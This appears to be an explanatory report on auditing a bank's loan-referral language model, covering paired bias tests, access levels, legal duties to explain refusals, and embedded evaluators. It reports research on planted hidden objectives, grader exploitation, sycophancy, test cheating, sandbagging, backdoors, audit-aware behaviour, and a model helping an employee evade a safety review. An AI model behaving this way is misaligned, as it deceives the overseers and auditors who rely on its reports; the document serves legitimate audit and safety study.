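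On a hosted model, some of these differences are random. If the model answers "refer" 90% of the time, two identical calls will disagree in 18% of cases ($2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$). The auditor can measure this background rate by including pairs in which both copies have the same name.

Pairing also requires far fewer calls. Suppose 5% of pairs get different decisions and the true disparity is two percentage points. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 980 pairs, or 1,960 calls. Comparing two separate groups of applicants with approval rates near 27% would take about 15,500 calls.

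A reliable gap in decisions between names shows that the name affected them, because the auditor changed nothing else. It doesn't show what the model inferred from the name, which could be race, social class or country of birth. The auditor can narrow this down by testing names that differ in class but not race.

A clean result is harder to interpret than a gap, because it covers only the inputs and prompt tested. In both the mortgage experiment and Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, large gaps appeared only under some prompts. If the bank revises its lending policy, it has to repeat the audit. The result also covers only the attribute that the auditor varied, so a model that ignored names but penalised certain postcodes would pass an audit that varied only names.

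Within those limits, an auditor who finds no different decisions in 1,500 pairs can use the rule of three to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate of different decisions is at most about 0.2%, provided that future applications resemble the sample.

The model may also behave differently if it recognises the audit. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a study by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, in which frontier models behaved differently depending on who they seemed to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but answers to apparent employees of AI companies tended to be more cautious. Newer models' reasoning no longer showed that they had recognised the person. In a paired audit, both copies of an application look equally like a test, so recognition alone wouldn't create a gap between their results, but it could hide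 one. Sending the pairs through the bank's production system, formatted like ordinary applications, reduces this risk.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with text-only access cannot examine an AI system rigorously. Google took nearly the opposite position in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance, such as auditing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code.

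They argue that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. A backdoor that responds to one unusual phrase could go undetected through any number of sensible tests. A developer who knows the test cases can also train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying fault. Even when the auditor does find a failure, its inputs and outputs may give little indication of how to fix it.

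White-box access makes the search more efficient. Gradients show which small input changes push the model towards a failure, so the auditor no longer has to guess. An auditor can also alter the activations directly to look for internal states that lead to harmful outputs, even without knowing what text would produce those states. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that the developer trained the model not to display.

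The table applies the main techniques that Casper and colleagues discuss to the bank's auditor.

| Technique | Access it needs | Available for GPT-6 Astra? |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets, paired inputs and manual attacks | Text | Yes |
| Attacks developed on an open model | Text | Yes, but they may not transfer |
| Attacks guided by token probabilities | Log-probabilities | No |
| Attacks guided by gradients | Gradients | No |
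| Attacks on activations, and mechanistic interpretability | Weights or activations | No |
| Review of code, data and documentation | Outside-the-box | For the bank's part only |

The argument is strongest for rare failures. If a certain phrase in a loan note makes the model approve any loan, and one note in ten million contains it, an audit of past loan requests will almost certainly miss it. But auditors of a lending application often want to know how the bank treats ordinary applicants, and they can learn that from a random sample.

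Their example of what internals could prove is less convincing. They consider an auditor who wants to know whether a model tells conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. If no classifier could read the user's politics from the activations, that would be better evidence of even-handedness than any number of example conversations. The logic is sound, but a capable model will usually represent something the user has just told it, and the test would then fail even if the model treated everyone alike. Similarly, in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment, the two groups' activations differed but their approval rates were almost the same.

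Casper and colleagues also say that explanations based on altering inputs are frequently misleading, and that gradients give auditors better tools. Such explanations do fail, but redundancy also makes plain gradients fail, and integrated gradients did little better than chance in experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues.

They recommend that audit reports state what access the auditor had, which is hard to dispute. A finding of no disparity means much less if the auditor tested 50 notes through a public API than if the bank opened its code and let the auditor run thousands of pairs.

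### Finding planted behaviours

Researchers can test the value of internal access by training a model to have a hidden flaw and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four teams to audit a model whose hidden objective involved exploiting the system that graded its answers. The three teams with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only an API, did not. With only four teams, and with weights and training data provided together, the experiment can't show how much the weights contributed, since the training data alone might have been enough.

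Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations that displayed it or invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all.

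An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
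| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion removes the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, so the model just continues a text. User sampling has the model write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. The versions that did best used a helper model to write a varied batch of prompts. Without this help, the three tools did no better than ordinary chat, because the agent seldom used them well.

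Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that their agent performs best with black-box tools. However, the bank's auditor might not be able to use any of the three best tools on GPT-6 Astra, because they require control over the raw prompt or the start of the answer, which many chat APIs don't offer. The 35.5% result for ordinary chat is a better guide to what an API customer could achieve.

Tools that use the model's internals helped on some models and hurt on others. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points. No tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training.

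Individual cases varied even more. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With ordinary chat, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs on one model. Sparse features raised this to 8 by drawing the agent's attention to regulation, and a tool that describes activations in words raised it to 14. But text completion and prefilling, each with a helper model, both reached 15. Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped find it, but user sampling found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model because the model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic.

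These results depend on the agent as well as its tools. When one model secretly cheated on programming tests, sparse features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might learn more from the same activations. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to detect, since fine-tuning for a narrow purpose can leave clear traces inside a model.

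Text-only access has a more basic weakness when a model deliberately hides an ability. If the model imitates a less capable one well enough, both give the same answers to every test, and an auditor can't tell them apart from the text. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which text-only access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. This matters for safety testing, but less for a loan decision, where the bank wants to know what the model does with an application rather than what it could do.

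### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Audits of an application more often start from something odd that the model did by itself. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system to explain such behaviour. It works in four steps:

1. Collect 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Have another language model flag unexpected behaviour.
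3. Have an agent make 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collecting new responses after each one to see how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a separate judge check whether the results support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers that the function returns. After the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Editing the text was enough to show that the names had caused the error. An investigation cost about one or two dollars.

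Karvonen and colleagues then used the measured results to test tools that read activations. Claude Opus 4.8, the predictor, read a conversation and a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it could also use sparse features or one of two kinds of model trained to describe activations in words. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either model studied. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools.

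The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool explicitly identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Probes have the same limitation.

The experiment excluded activation patching, because a predictor that could intervene on the model could nearly measure the answer instead of predicting it. The result therefore counts only against reading activations. It is still good news for the bank's auditor, who can test whether a different note would have led to a different answer by sending that note to the model. This test is more reliable than the activation readings were in the experiment.

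The auditor needs to see the whole prompt. In another of these investigations, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review because a line in the system prompt told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". An auditor who has the system prompt can delete that line and see what happens. Neither the chat window nor the provider's weights would reveal the line.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

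A few outside organisations now have much deeper access than any customer. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models.

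OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

- Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team is investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them aligned and under control.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
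- Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve safety.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks, with access to models' raw reasoning.

One reason for evaluators to work inside the company is that problems can arise long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught a recent incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research (2026) had also argued in May that evaluators need white-box access because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

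The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is "not comparable" to what employees have.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who complained that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

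Publication is the other point of dispute. On 14 October, METR set out its approach to risk assessment and proposed testing how well companies monitor their own models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another monitoring assessment of that kind. Under METR's approach, a company may redact confidential information, but METR keeps the right to disclose that the company did so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

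METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. Readers get METR's main conclusions about risk but can't check much of the reasoning behind them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published two weeks earlier, had no redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed it. But that review drew only on Anthropic's own report, so there was less to redact.

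OpenAI's assessors work under similar terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding about how the company makes decisions.

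Some critics doubt that the arrangement can be independent at all. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who share offices and socialise with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. He also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents. Both concerns are hard to satisfy together, because auditors become part of the workplace through the conversations they need to have with staff.

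Most of this has little bearing on the loan applicant, because the evaluators are examining the base model and the company that trains it. They could establish that GPT-6 Astra doesn't sabotage its successors without seeing a credit file, the bank's system prompt or its referral threshold. The bank's auditor can read the evaluators' published reports for general warnings about the model, but has none of their access.

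Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that could help, in which an auditor develops a test on a mock version of a model and the company runs it on the real one, so the weights never leave its servers. The bank's auditor could write a test on gpt-oss-120b that removes a direction for race. OpenAI could then run the test on GPT-6 Astra, using the bank's prompts, and return only the number of decisions that changed. The test would have to find the direction separately in each model, because a direction found in one has no meaning in the other. OpenAI would also have to build and pay for the service, and has little commercial reason to do so unless regulators or large customers demand it.

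### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

Suppose the loan officer refuses the application after the referral. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, entitle the applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The bank can't merely say that she failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* that this duty applies even when a lender relies on complex algorithms. A legal commentary on JD Supra added that using another company's model doesn't excuse the lender. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, and the law firm Krieg DeVault lists it in a summary of the guidance withdrawn that day. The withdrawal removed the CFPB's interpretation but left the statute and Regulation B in place, so the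 bank still has to give reasons.

A second circular, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), states that lenders that use AI may not rely on the checklist of reasons in the CFPB's sample forms if those reasons don't describe the real ones. A bank that wants to cite this circular should first check whether it is still in force, for instance in Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker*. The underlying requirement to give specific reasons doesn't depend on the circular.

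Text-level attribution could plausibly meet this requirement. The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't prescribe a single method for selecting reasons from a credit-scoring system, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Missed payment last spring" could be an adequate reason without an explanation of the model's activations. The bank would need to have tested the model that made the decision, not an open surrogate.

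Some weaknesses of attribution become legal risks here. Under the commentary on credit scoring, a lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. A bank that relied on leave-one-out would omit the missed payment from its letter if the file mentioned it twice. Deletion would also miss a reason such as an unstated income. To test for that, the engineers would have to add a sentence about income and see whether the answer changes.

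When a loan officer makes the decision, the reasons in the letter must reflect what the officer considered. If the officer refused the loan because of a document the model never saw, even a perfect explanation of why the model output "refer" would be the wrong explanation for the letter. The bank therefore has to record the officer's reasons as well.

Copying the model's own explanation into the letter would be risky, since models often fail to mention what influenced them. An auditor with text-only access can check the reasons in a sample of letters using the same paired deletions that test a surrogate's explanations.

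### Explanations under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice explained this right in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit inadequate.

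The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

This favours explanations at the level of the text. The applicant could not use GPT-6 Astra's weights even if OpenAI published them. The court had in mind statements like "we would have approved the loan if you had not missed the payment". But the bank has to make sure that such a statement is true. In the loan table, the missed payment has the largest attribution, yet "refer" remains the more likely answer without it.

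To give the applicant a true statement of this kind, the engineers need to search for a change that does reverse the answer. They might find that the model usually approves the loan if the note adds that she repaid the missed amount within a week. Telling her this would be more useful than giving her a list of scores. On GPT-6 Astra, they would need to run both versions of the note repeatedly to establish that the change usually reverses the answer.

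It is less certain that such examples would fully describe the "procedure and principles" behind a language model's answer. The case concerned a credit score, and a company that designs a scoring system can normally state the system's principles. The bank can describe its prompt, lending policy and threshold, but it can't say whether the model followed the policy as intended. A court might accept the tested examples as the best available account, or it might question whether a bank should use a model it can explain only this way.

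The ruling also requires a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret to submit it to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. The bank could submit its prompts and rules, but not GPT-6 Astra's weights, which it doesn't have.

The right applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank has a weaker argument that referring an application to a loan officer keeps it outside this category if the officer nearly always follows the model. This is because, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court treated a score as a decision in itself when lenders drew strongly on it.

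Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in that it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Someone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system to explain what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The bank, not OpenAI, would have to provide this explanation. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

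The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit and hiring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter from most of these duties, so lawyers could dispute whether the delay covers it. But Article 86 depends on the Act's classification of a system as high-risk, so it is hard to use before that classification takes effect.

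Attribution by deletion could supply the main elements of the decision, such as the missed payment and the steady job, but it can't describe the model's role. To explain that role, the bank would have to disclose that "refer" sends an application to a loan officer, at what probability this happens, and how often the officer overrules the model. All of this is in the bank's own records, so it could provide it without further access to GPT-6 Astra.
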